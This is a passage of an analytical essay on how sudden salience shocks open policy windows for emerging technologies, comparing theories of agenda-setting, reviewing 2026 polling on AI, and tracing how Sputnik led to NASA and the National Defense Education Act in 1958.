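# Sudden salience shocks and the policy windows they open for emerging technologies

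## What salience shocks and policy windows are

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Within a year the US Congress had created a civilian space agency, NASA, and passed the National Defense Education Act, which put federal money into science teaching and student loans. In February 1997 a research institute in Scotland announced that it had produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within weeks, members of Congress introduced bills to ban human cloning, but Congress has never passed one.

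Both events were salience shocks. The *salience* of an issue is how much attention it gets compared with other issues at the same time. It differs from *concern*, which is how worried people tell pollsters they are. A *salience shock* is an abrupt rise in salience traceable to a datable event. It may open a *policy window*, a limited period in which a proposal has a much better chance of adoption than before or after. Proposals can still fail during a window, as the cloning bills did.

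Three other cases are similar to these two. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In 2010, the documentary *Gasland* brought the complaints of people living near fracking sites, where companies pump water, sand and chemicals into rock to release gas, to a national audience. On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use for free.

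Political scientists have four main accounts of what happens in such periods. The accounts overlap a good deal, but they differ on whether a burst of attention creates institutions that outlast it.

### Kingdon's three streams

The idea of a policy window comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon wanted to know how a subject gets onto the *agenda*, the short list of matters officials are seriously attending to at a given time. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis trace his approach to a 1972 model of organisations as "organized anarchies", whose members are short of time, unsure what they want and constantly joining and leaving. On this view, problems, proposals and politics develop separately, in what Kingdon calls streams, and government seldom finds a problem, compares the remedies and picks the best.

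In the problem stream, a bad condition becomes a problem when people come to think that government should do something about it. Statistics, complaints about an existing programme or a sudden event can persuade them. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government draft proposals, criticise each other's drafts and revise them. According to Schiff's (2023) summary of the theory in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, a draft survives if it looks technically and financially feasible and fits the values of those who would have to accept it. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and pressure from interest groups. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts even the appointment of a new judge as a change in this stream.

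Most of the time these streams develop separately. A specialist can spend ten years refining a licensing scheme for a danger that no senator has heard of. Then a reactor fails, or a new president takes office, and officials start looking for proposals. Someone still has to persuade them that the scheme addresses the problem and that they should vote for it now. Kingdon calls this work coupling, and the people or groups who do it *policy entrepreneurs*. i2Insights' *A primer on policy entrepreneurs* quotes his description of their defining trait, a willingness to invest "time, energy, reputation, and sometimes money" in the hope of a later return.

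The proposal usually comes before the problem. Kingdon writes that entrepreneurs "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). They need a solution ready because attention often moves on before anyone could work one out from scratch. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that many windows open but most close unused. According to Kingdon, a window may close because officials decide they have dealt with the matter, or because they try, fail and don't care to try again. It may also close because the proposal's sponsor leaves office or the event drops out of the news. A window has reached *closure* once legislatures and agencies stop adopting new measures that trace back to the shock.

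Scholars cite this framework far more often than they use it. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or later surveys of the theory, but only 334 whose abstracts described applying it. They also repeat an earlier review's complaint that analysts use the same terms but define them differently. A loose version of the theory is almost impossible to refute, because after any law passes, one can say that the streams must have met. A stricter version can be tested. If Kingdon is right, laws that pass soon after a shock should have recognisable drafts from before it, and if no acceptable draft exists, a shock should produce little more than hearings and speeches.

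### Why attention rises and fades

Why the public loses interest is a question that the economist Anthony Downs had taken up twelve years before Kingdon's book. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, was writing about the new American enthusiasm for the environment, and argued that attention to most domestic problems passes through the same five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage, experts and a few interest groups are alarmed and the public is not, although conditions are often at their worst.
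2. Alarmed discovery follows, typically after some dramatic series of events. A euphoric confidence comes with it that the country can solve the problem soon.
3. People gradually learn what a solution would cost. Part of the cost is that the problem grows out of arrangements from which many of them benefit: cars cause smog and congestion, and millions of Americans like having cars.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and stop thinking about it, others are bored, and by this time a newer issue has usually reached its own stage of alarm.
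5. In the post-problem stage the issue survives in "a twilight realm of lesser attention", with occasional revivals.

Downs thought that only some issues follow this pattern. These issues, he wrote, hurt a minority, usually less than 15 per cent of the population. They come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and they bore viewers once the riots are no longer on television. Poverty meets all of these conditions, but human cloning in 1997 fits badly because nobody was suffering from it. That is a reason to be careful when applying Downs's stages, which describe social problems, to new technologies.

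Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones start instead from the limited attention of government itself. Their theory, punctuated equilibrium, holds that policy goes through long periods of small adjustments and occasional large, rapid changes. As Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) explain in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Congress and the president can take up only one or a few prominent issues at a time. They leave thousands of others to small communities of specialists, who work on them in parallel and make only small changes. A policy monopoly exists where a single interest dominates such a community and a simple, attractive image supports the arrangement. Civilian nuclear power was a policy monopoly for as long as Americans associated it with economic progress and technical expertise.

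Opponents can break a monopoly by spreading a different image, such as one of danger, and by moving the issue to another *venue*. A venue is the body that decides an issue, whether a legislature, an agency, a court, a state, a town or an industry association. A group that loses in Washington can try the states, or vice versa. Once the issue reaches Congress and the president, newcomers get involved, most of whom want change, and each change makes the next one easier. For example, in the late 1960s press coverage of crime, congressional hearings on it and the share of Americans who named it the country's most important problem all rose together. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures of attention stopped moving together after 1968, and the specialists regained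 control of the issue.

Under this theory, a salience shock can bring a technology subsidies and a friendly agency as readily as a ban. Baumgartner and Jones (1991) distinguish waves of enthusiasm from waves of criticism in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their main book on the subject. They argue that during periods of enthusiasm, an industry and the officials who share its interests build institutions that protect it for decades. Nuclear power had such a period in the 1950s, when Americans expected atomic electricity to be "too cheap to meter". Two decades later the public thought nuclear power was dangerous, and the industry lost that protection.

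The fourth account is about the event. Kingdon used the term *focusing event* broadly, for a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or even a policymaker's personal experience. *During Disaster* (2021), a paper that tries to refine the concept, calls that definition "imprecise, discursive, and inductive". Thomas Birkland had already replaced it with a list of conditions in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The event must be sudden and relatively rare. It must do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm to come, and the harm must affect or threaten a definable place or community. The public and policymakers must learn of the event at virtually the same time, so industries and agencies lose their usual head start in describing what happened. Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because one can only find out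 afterwards whether an event changed the agenda.

### What attention leaves behind

These accounts differ on what matters after a shock. For Kingdon, it is the drafts already in circulation and the people promoting them, and for Birkland, it is the harm the event revealed and the people it affected. In Downs's account, the time available to pass a measure depends on how quickly the public discovers the costs, so a measure that looks cheap should have longer. Baumgartner and Jones would expect the biggest changes where an issue moves beyond its specialists and reaches a new venue. They also allow that a minor event can set off a major change if pressure has been building for years, which makes the size of the event a poor guide to the size of the response.

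Downs thought that a surge of public attention has lasting effects even after it fades. The institutions and programmes that governments set up at the peak "almost always persist", he wrote, and problems that have been through the cycle get more attention and effort on average than those that have not. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency behind the War on Poverty of the 1960s, which still existed at the time. Congress replaced it in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981, but Head Start, a preschool programme that began under it, outlived both.

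Baumgartner and Jones make the stronger claim that the new institutions redistribute power, so when the issue returns to specialists, they are a different group working under different rules. Kingdon developed his framework to explain how issues reach the agenda, and it explains much less about what happens to a law ten years later. Birkland's definition neither supports nor contradicts Baumgartner and Jones's claim.

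Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, coded 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982 as foundings, abolitions or what they call successions, in which a new body replaces an old one with a similar task. The changes came in bursts. Two-thirds of those in environmental policy, for example, fell in the 1970s. In five areas (defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transportation), activity after the peak decade was still 66 per cent higher on average than before it. Many of the changes that followed the foundings were successions. In commerce, successions rose from 38 per cent of changes in the 1930s, when the New Deal set up many new bodies, to 76 per cent in the 1940s.

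The 66 per cent is probably too high. Peters and Hogwood's "1970s" run to the middle of 1982, which inflates the count for the later period. Transportation peaked in the 1960s, and its 22 changes over the next twelve and a half years represent a lower yearly rate than its 20 in the 1950s. The evidence from welfare is much stronger, with 25 changes after its peak decade against 7 in the decade before it. Peters and Hogwood also concede that a reorganisation can rearrange government units without changing what they do. Their figures are decent evidence that government seldom returns to where it stood before a peak, but weaker evidence of *durability*, which means that a particular measure is still in force, funded and enforced after salience has fallen.

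### Crises, critical junctures and warning shots

The terms "crisis" and "critical juncture" cover some of the same events as "salience shock". A crisis is a threat that forces officials to decide quickly and without enough information. Many crises are salience shocks, but regulators can rescue a bank over a weekend before the public hears of it. A salience shock can also occur without a crisis, as when Dolly the cloned sheep drew wide attention but threatened nobody. A critical juncture, a term from the historical study of institutions, is a short period whose choices constrain politics for decades. Identifying one takes years because it depends on the consequences. Researchers can identify a salience shock within weeks from attention alone, and it may turn out to have had no consequences.

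Writers on AI risk often use the term "warning shot" for an event that does limited or no harm but gives evidence of much worse to come. An event that gives such evidence is a warning shot even if almost nobody outside a laboratory notices it. A salience shock need not carry any information about danger. Some writers call ChatGPT's release a warning shot, arguing that it made future risks vivid to politicians.

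ChatGPT is an awkward case for Birkland's definition too. It meets some of the conditions, since OpenAI released it on a known day and policymakers could try it as soon as the public could. But there was no accident, and no harm concentrated in a particular town or group of victims. The release revealed that a machine could write a passable essay or working code on request. One could argue that this capability hinted at future harms, but then nearly every impressive new technology would be a focusing event. Sputnik fits the definition better, since a rocket that can lift a satellite can also carry a warhead, and Three Mile Island fits it clearly.

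Birkland (2018) argues that Kingdon's original notion of a focusing event was too broad, and loosening the definition to include ChatGPT would bring back the problem Birkland set out to fix. "Salience shock" is the safer term, because anyone using it claims only that attention rose on a particular date.

Schiff coded 63 US federal AI policy documents from 2016 to 2020. He found that the overwhelming majority of the focusing events and indicators in them concerned economic benefits and rivalry between states, while few concerned social or ethical harm.

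A salience shock that involves no accident also gives policy entrepreneurs less material for their arguments, or at least vaguer material. Birkland describes focusing events as supplying advocates with the rhetorical devices they need to argue for a particular change. Hardly anyone doubts that a partial meltdown is about reactor safety, but people disagreed about which problem ChatGPT raised. Different advocates focused on cheating in schools, copyright, lost jobs, disinformation, competition with China and human extinction, and each issue implied a different law and often a different venue.

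## How to tell a salience shock from widespread concern

In the autumn of 2026, most Americans thought AI was moving too fast, but hardly any called it the country's main problem. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing "too fast" (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, October 8, 2026). When Gallup asked adults in September to name the country's most important problem, only 1% gave an answer that Gallup files under "advancement of computers/technology" (Gallup, *Most Important Problem*).

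Gallup's September interviews began on the 1st, so a change of mood between the two polls is unlikely to explain the gap. AP-NORC measured concern by asking about AI alone, so people could answer "too fast" without ranking AI against other problems. Gallup measured salience, because its question required people to weigh AI against rent, immigration and war. If the two samples are comparable, roughly one in sixty of the people who think AI is moving too fast would also name technology as the top problem.

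### Gallup's open question

Gallup's wording is "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers offer no list of answers. For the July 2026 round, Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone between July 1 and 19. People can name more than one problem, so the July answers add up to 133%. These are the percentages for four of the categories in 2026:

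| Problem named | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government, poor leadership | 32 | 29 | 28 | 28 | 26 | 26 | 28 | 25 | 30 |
| Cost of living, inflation | 11 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 13 |
| War in the Middle East | 1 | <1 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Computers, technology | <1 | <1 | <1 | 1 | <1 | <1 | <1 | 1 | 1 |

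The war with Iran began at the end of February, after that month's interviews. Mentions of war in the Middle East rose from under 1% to 5% in March and 8% in April, which is how a salience shock looks in this kind of data. Mentions of inflation once rose about as fast, from 1% in September 2021 to 7% that November (Gallup, 2021). But people were reacting to months of rising prices rather than to an event on a particular date, so that increase was not a salience shock.

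Technology shows neither pattern. One per cent of 1,200 people is 12, and "under 1%" in July means six at most, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. Gallup (2026) also recorded 1% in December 2025 and April 2026, and both times the figure fell the next month.

The 1% probably understates how much people think about AI. Someone who fears losing a job to a chatbot may answer "jobs", and someone who blames data centres for a higher electricity bill may answer "the cost of living". RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern, against 21% who said job loss. Still, only 1% named unemployment in September, so even if all of them had AI in mind, technology's share would rise to about 2%.

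Gallup's question has other limits that matter more for emerging technologies. Gallup asks about problems, so the question can't measure a wave of enthusiasm like the one Baumgartner and Jones describe for nuclear power in the 1950s. It is also too coarse for small issues, since attention to a technology could grow fivefold and still round to zero. And Gallup has asked the question monthly only since 2001, and occasionally before that (Gallup 2009), so researchers can't expect to find readings from just before and just after Sputnik, Three Mile Island or Dolly.

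### Lists, headlines, searches and hearings

Many pollsters read out or display a list of issues instead. In October 2026, Rowland (2026), in *Poll*, reported that 46% of registered voters put inflation among their top three issues, while 13% chose the national debt and government spending. In Gallup's open question a month earlier, 13% had named inflation and 2% the debt. Some of the gap exists because three choices give every issue more chances to be picked. But the debt gained proportionally more than inflation did, probably because a list reminds people of issues they would not have raised themselves. Any list that includes AI will increase the share of people who choose it in the same way.

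Rating scales measure salience even less directly. Pew Research Center (2026) asked people how big a problem each item on a fixed list was, so a respondent could call all of them very big. Gallup's rankings also change with the question format. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), healthcare was one of the three leading issues, along with the economy and the Iran war, though just 3% had named it unprompted in September.

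Open questions have a similar weakness, since someone has to decide how to group the answers. Napolitan News Service (2026), which uses a Google AI tool to sort its answers, combined Iran, foreign policy and war into one category in May. It placed 26% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats in that category. Gallup's three closest categories totaled about 9% of adults that month. The samples differ, but the pollsters' different categories surely account for part of the gap.

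To identify a shock, though, the change in an issue's salience matters more than its level. A list that exaggerates AI's salience by the same amount every month would still reveal a sudden jump, provided the pollster keeps the list and the wording fixed. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) found that inflation had led its list for four years, so an issue can evidently have very high salience for years without any shock.

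Researchers who need more frequent data than a monthly poll count news stories or internet searches. News counts go back far enough to cover all five cases and can show the day a jump began. But they measure what editors chose to print, and a simple count gives a product review or a story about share prices the same weight as a story about regulation. Google's search data start only in 2004 and are scaled from 0 to 100 relative to the peak in the chosen period, so a tall spike may represent few people. The data also do not show why people searched. Many people who typed "ChatGPT" in December 2022 presumably wanted to use it and had no view on how to govern it.

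Hearings and bills measure officials' attention. Bills are the weaker measure because a member of Congress can introduce one in an afternoon, and most of the thousands introduced in each Congress never advance. Committee time is scarce, so chairs who hold a run of hearings on one subject have put off something else. But chairs also schedule hearings to embarrass a president or please a donor, and a party that controls no committees can schedule hardly any.

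None of these measures is enough on its own. Baumgartner and Jones's evidence on crime in the 1960s is persuasive because three of them rose together. When only one changes, it may be unclear whose attention shifted.

### What Americans told pollsters about AI

In three polls, a clear majority said AI was moving too fast. A Fox News survey in January 2026 put the share at 59%, as RealClearPolling reported. In May, YouGov (2026) found 71% who said "too fast", 27% who said "about right" and 2% who said "too slowly". In October, AP-NORC found 64% who thought AI was moving too fast. The polls used different samples and wording, so these figures are not evidence that worry rose in spring and fell in autumn.

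Small changes in a question's wording also change what the answers mean. In March, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but an AI enthusiast could also give that answer. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, put about half of Americans in the "more concerned than excited" group, but that question asks people to weigh two feelings, and someone can feel both strongly. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The parties had been much closer on speed in May, at 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans.

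Comparisons over time need the same question from the same pollster. A Gallup survey with Bentley University (Gallup, 2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that the share of workers worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%.

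The two questions can't show whether that growth in worry was a salience shock, because they measure concern. They are also annual, and an annual poll can't distinguish a steady drift from a jump in one week. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the same core questions to about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July, which can date a change, but only to within a few months. The rise is better described as growing concern unless someone can connect it to a dated event and show that AI rose relative to other issues. Gallup's table gives no sign of such a rise up to September.

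### ChatGPT's first nine weeks on Twitter

In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) studied how Twitter users reacted to ChatGPT. They collected 3.8 million tweets that mentioned ChatGPT between its release on November 30, 2022 and February 1, 2023, written by 1.6 million users in 117 countries. They used GPT-4o mini, a later OpenAI model, to label each tweet as positive, neutral or negative towards ChatGPT, and 87% of the labels in a sample they checked by hand were correct. They used the same model to infer users' countries and jobs from their profiles, and looked up the writing, programming and mathematics skills each job requires in O*NET, a US database of occupations.

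About a fifth of the users had joined the conversation within twelve days. Activity fell in mid-December and picked up again in January, when news broke of Microsoft's investment and a paid version. Over the whole period, 51% of tweets were neutral and 31% positive, which leaves about 18% negative.

People's jobs weakly predicted the sentiment of their tweets. Each additional point on the mathematics scale multiplied the odds of a positive rather than a neutral tweet by about 1.09, and each additional point on the writing scale multiplied them by about 0.90. Programmers tended to join early and writers late. A burst of anger from writers, editors and art directors followed a man's December 10 tweet about publishing a children's book he had made with ChatGPT and other AI tools. Users in more individualistic countries joined earlier but were more negative, although the researchers had expected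 them to be more positive.

Rauchfleisch and colleagues conclude that the discussion became more critical because sceptics joined it, and that early users did not change their minds. The first claim has decent support, since people who joined later were less positive on average. The second is less certain because the test uses one average score per user, which can't show whether someone who was enthusiastic in December had become critical by the end of January. Testing that would require comparing the same users' early and late tweets.

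If the finding about the newcomers is right, it matters for policy windows because the people who define a technology in its first days are different from those who later lobby over it. An official who judged the politics of ChatGPT from the first week of tweets would have heard mostly from programmers and underestimated the opposition.

The study is weaker evidence of salience than its size suggests. The researchers collected only tweets about ChatGPT, so they can't say how much of Twitter users' attention it took from the World Cup or the war in Ukraine. Twitter's users were also never typical of the public. The researchers accept this, but argue that a platform full of technologists, journalists and consultants is a good place to watch interested groups debate. That seems fair, but it means the study covers attentive professionals more than voters.

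### GPT-3, DALL-E and DeepSeek

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, astonished many AI researchers with how well it wrote. It got some newspaper coverage, but OpenAI at first admitted only developers from a waiting list, and few legislators would have recognised the name. ChatGPT ran on a refined descendant of the same model, so most of the extra attention it received came from offering a free website and a chat box that needed no instructions. Anyone who tried to predict the shock by tracking what models could do would have expected it two years too early.

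DALL-E is a harder case because the public could see the results. OpenAI's image generator filled social media with strange pictures in 2022 and was open to everyone by that September, two months before ChatGPT. Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest three reasons it caused much less discussion than ChatGPT. More jobs involve producing text than pictures, readers find machine-written text harder to detect, and Microsoft's backing gave ChatGPT legitimacy. The first reason is the most convincing. Microsoft's backing can't explain the initial surge, which was over before the January announcements. DALL-E did alarm illustrators, so it may well have been a salience shock within that profession, though not in national politics.

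On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 for anyone to download. Specialists had been discussing the company's cheap, capable models since December. On January 27, DeepSeek's free app was at the top of Apple's US download chart, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. The investor Marc Andreessen had just called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

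This was a salience shock, but it began with the stock-market fall, a week after the release, and mainly affected investors and officials. The measures it clearly led to were narrow. Texas banned the app from state government devices on January 31, Australia did the same for its federal government a few days later, and members of the US House introduced a similar bill. DeepSeek does not explain the whole of the Trump administration's turn towards competition with China in AI, because Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on January 20, a week before the market fell. Andreessen's phrase was in effect a prediction that the United States would respond as it had in 1957, and nobody could have known that in the same week.

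### Whose attention a law needs

Officials must pay attention to an issue to pass a law on it, but the public doesn't always have to. Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices within days, before any popular demand for a ban could have formed. Even in 1957, Sputnik may have alarmed officials and journalists more than it alarmed most of the public.

Public attention matters most when a proposal has organised opponents. Banning one foreign app costs American companies nothing, but licensing the developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) would be expensive for some of the richest companies in the world, which can afford to lobby for as long as it takes. Legislators will be more willing to oppose these companies if voters are likely to remember the vote.

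High concern with low salience makes it fairly safe for legislators to regulate AI but puts little pressure on them to do so. If 64% of people think AI is moving too fast but only 1% call technology the main problem, legislators can also vote against regulation, or never hold a vote, at little political risk. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that AP-NORC itself found AI well behind the economy and living costs when it compared issues before the midterm elections. A salience shock among the public would make opposing or avoiding regulation riskier even if nobody's opinion of AI changed, because more people would vote on the opinion they already had.

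National averages can also hide a shock in one place. EconoTimes cites another poll in which 72% of respondents opposed having an AI data centre in their community. The question is hypothetical for most of them, but it may be the main issue of the year in a town where a developer has just applied for a permit. The council that decides on the permit answers to that town's residents, and Gallup's national sample of 1,200 would probably include none of them.

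## Sputnik and the proposals that were ready before it

In July 1955 the United States announced it would launch a scientific satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. The Soviet Union announced a similar plan a few days later. Few Americans noticed, and most assumed the United States would launch first.

Sputnik weighed 184 pounds, almost nine times as much as the satellite the US Navy was preparing for its new Vanguard rocket. Its weight suggested that Soviet missiles could reach American cities. On November 3, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 2, which weighed about 1,120 pounds and carried a dog. The first American attempt to launch a satellite failed on December 6, when a Vanguard exploded on its launch pad in front of the press and earned the nicknames "Flopnik" and "Kaputnik".

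Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democratic majority in the Senate, began arranging an inquiry on the night Sputnik went up. That is the recollection of an aide who was with him in Texas, in NASA's *Legislative Origins of the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1998), an oral history. Johnson's subcommittee on military preparedness opened its hearings on November 25 and heard 73 witnesses. Its recommendations in January mostly concerned missiles, but they mentioned an independent agency as one way to run a space programme. The main steps in 1958 were these:

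| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January 27 | President Eisenhower sends Congress his education proposals |
| January 31 | An Army rocket launches Explorer 1, the first American satellite |
| February 7 | The Defense Department sets up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to run its space and anti-missile projects |
| March 5 | Eisenhower's advisers recommend a civilian space agency, and he agrees |
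| April 2 | Eisenhower asks Congress to create the agency |
| June 2 and 16 | The House and then the Senate pass different versions of the bill |
| July 29 | Eisenhower signs the National Aeronautics and Space Act, which creates NASA |
| September 2 | Eisenhower signs the National Defense Education Act |
| October 1 | NASA opens |

### What existed before the launch

Kingdon's theory implies that these measures should have recognisable precursors from before October 1957, and the satellite did. In September 1956 an Army team under Wernher von Braun, designer of Germany's V-2 missile, fired a rocket to an altitude of 682 miles, high enough to release a satellite. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time* (Cornell University Press), a deputy defence secretary told Eisenhower after Sputnik that the Army could have orbited a satellite at least a year earlier. The administration had chosen the slower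 Vanguard project to avoid disrupting missile work and to let scientists share the results freely. On the day Sputnik was launched, von Braun told the incoming defence secretary, Neil McElroy, that he needed 60 days. The Pentagon announced on November 8 that he could proceed, and Explorer 1 was in orbit 84 days later.

NASA also had a predecessor, though it was an organisation rather than a bill. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) had researched flight for the government since 1915. Its general counsel, Paul Dembling, recalled that about a quarter of its budget was going to space research when Sputnik launched. The committee kept quiet about this for fear of criticism in Congress. But Dembling didn't start writing a space bill until January or early February 1958, after the policy window had opened.

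ARPA fits the theory worst. Willis Shapley, who worked on defence at the White House's Bureau of the Budget, said that an agency cutting across the Army, Navy and Air Force would have been "unthinkable without Sputnik". McElroy announced the idea in mid-November and had the agency running twelve weeks later. Shapley did mention a precedent, a committee of senior officials that had been making quick decisions on ballistic missiles. But that is too loose a precedent to count as an early draft of ARPA, since almost any new agency has one like it. The better explanation is that McElroy didn't need years of preparation, because he could design ARPA inside his own department and needed only a short clause from Congress.

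### How school aid became national defence

The education act had the longest history of the three. For years, supporters of federal aid to schools had gotten bills through the Senate, but the House had killed them. In a Senate Historical Office interview, *The National Defense Education Act* (1983), Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, said the US Chamber of Commerce and its allies relied on "Reds, race, and religion" to defeat the bills. They warned of federal control and subversive teaching, and Protestant groups objected to any money that might reach Catholic schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black congressman from New York, would propose denying funds to segregated schools, and southern members would then vote against the whole bill.

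Shortly after the launch, McClure sent his chairman, Lister Hill of Alabama, a memo arguing that Sputnik was their chance. Hill's staff asked scientific societies, engineers and language teachers what they needed and had a list by mid-December. They worked out the essentials of a bill in Montgomery with Carl Elliott, another Alabama Democrat, who chaired a House education subcommittee. Elliott's aide Mary Jolley recalled in WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms* that his education bills had stalled and that he was already holding hearings on the subject when Sputnik was launched.

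The administration also had a plan. *Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration* (Johanningmeier, 2012) traces it to a committee that Eisenhower set up in 1953 to study the shortage of scientists and engineers. Marion Folsom, the secretary responsible for education, later said that he and Eisenhower had decided before Sputnik to shift their focus from school construction, where desegregation amendments kept getting in the way, to mathematics and science. According to McClure, Folsom's department found out what Hill's staff were asking the experts, asked the same people and produced a similar bill. Each man was speaking well after the event and had a reason to say his side came first. Either way, the congressional committee took provisions from both bills, and much of what it took predated Sputnik.

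McClure also claimed credit for what he called the "God-awful title". "How could you attack it?" he asked. Davis (2011), in *The NDEA and American Education*, recalls Senator Ralph Yarborough of Texas claiming credit for the same idea, and dates the change of name to June 1958. That is probably too late, since a February 5 version of Hill's bill held by the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center already has the title.

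The word "defense" helped most against the argument that Washington should stay out of education, because defence was plainly a federal responsibility. It also made it awkward to call the act socialist. When opponents did, McClure said, the sponsors could cite their witness Edward Teller, a physicist famous for his work on the hydrogen bomb. According to FEE, a libertarian organisation critical of the act, some members of Congress recognised the defence rationale as a "sales argument".

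The contents had to change as well as the title. Hill and Elliott offered loans, fellowships and grants for particular subjects, and left out the general funding for buildings and salaries that had led to the fights over segregation. The *National Defense Education Act of 1958* also had a section headed "Federal control of education prohibited", and the states wrote their own plans for spending the grants.

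The failure of a competing bill shows how much these changes mattered. The leaders of the National Education Association, the main teachers' organisation, wanted the Murray-Metcalf bill, which would have paid for school buildings and higher salaries. It went before the same Congress in the same months after Sputnik, but Davis recounts that it never reached the floor of either house. The effect of the label cannot be separated from that of the narrower contents, but the comparison shows that Sputnik would not have carried every education bill.

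Both sides still had to compromise. Eisenhower had asked for 10,000 college scholarships a year, and the Senate voted for 23,000. The House replaced them with loans, and the Senate accepted this in the final negotiations. McClure thought Elliott had planned the defeat so that opponents could reject the scholarships and then let the rest of the bill pass. The defence label also led to a loyalty oath. A Republican aide proposed requiring it of anyone who received money under the act, and Hill allowed it, expecting to remove it later. He couldn't, and Harvard, Yale and Columbia were soon protesting.

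The finished act had little to do with satellites. Davis agrees with the historian Wayne Urban that the act changed universities far more than schools and did little for science teaching. It paid for language institutes, school counsellors, research on educational film and doctoral fellowships in any field. These provisions are easier to explain from the list that Hill's staff had collected than from anything the Soviet Union had done.

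### Why NACA won the space programme

At the end of 1957 nobody had decided who would run a space programme, and several organisations wanted it. The Air Force hoped to do all the space research and operate the spacecraft. In November it created a Directorate of Astronautics, which McElroy abolished three days later because he didn't want any one service to take over the issue. The Army had von Braun's team. The Atomic Energy Commission argued that nuclear power would take Americans into space, and Senators Albert Gore and Clinton Anderson introduced bills to give it the job. Hubert Humphrey and Estes Kefauver proposed a new Department of Science and Technology, and some academics would have preferred to work through the National Academy of Sciences.

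Eisenhower leaned towards having the military run the space programme. When Republican leaders in Congress raised the idea of a civilian agency on February 4, 1958, he said that the country's main interest in space would be defence for some years, and that he did not think there was "an enemy on the moon". Shapley recalled 34 years later that the people in charge had not had the slightest doubt since November that the agency would be civilian. But Eisenhower's remarks date from the time, so the question was probably still open in February.

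James Killian, whom Eisenhower had appointed as his science adviser in November, changed the president's mind. Killian and his committee thought much of the country's activity in space would not be military. Eilene Galloway, who advised both Johnson and the House on the bill, pointed out that the Defense Department's statute did not cover uses such as weather forecasting and civilian communications. The committee considered the Atomic Energy Commission's work too remote from space, and expected Eisenhower to reject a new department. NACA was civilian, already existed and had worked with the armed services for decades. Eisenhower still worried that it would duplicate ARPA's work, but Killian answered that both agencies would need his approval for their projects.

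NACA also campaigned for the job. Its younger staff pressed its leaders to be more aggressive, and Dembling persuaded the leaders to let him write a bill, on the principle that "Washington operates on the first draft that it gets". He went through past rulings on what federal agencies could do, and gave the new agency every power he found another had lacked. Styles Bridges, the senior Republican on Johnson's space committee, would not meet NACA officials at the Capitol in case the Defense Department heard of it, so they used a hotel suite and an intermediary. The White House drafting team started from Dembling's text and kept most of the powers he had included.

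The plan was easier to accept because the military kept what it cared about most. The act left weapons, military operations and defence research with the Defense Department, including the reconnaissance satellite, the space project that interested Eisenhower most. Johnson wanted a council to coordinate the civilian and military programmes, but Eisenhower opposed the idea. They settled the dispute on July 7, when Johnson proposed that the president chair the council.

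In NASA's oral history, Gerald Siegel, the aide who was with Johnson on the night of the launch, says there would have been no Space Act in 1958 without Johnson. The Johnson presidential library helped organise the oral history event and several participants had worked for Johnson, which is reason to discount the praise a little. But Siegel's claim is modest, since he accepts that an act might have passed in 1959 or 1960. H. Guyford Stever, who advised both NACA and the Air Force, thought satellites were inevitable once ballistic missiles existed, but agreed that Johnson got the law passed sooner.

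### Was there a panic?

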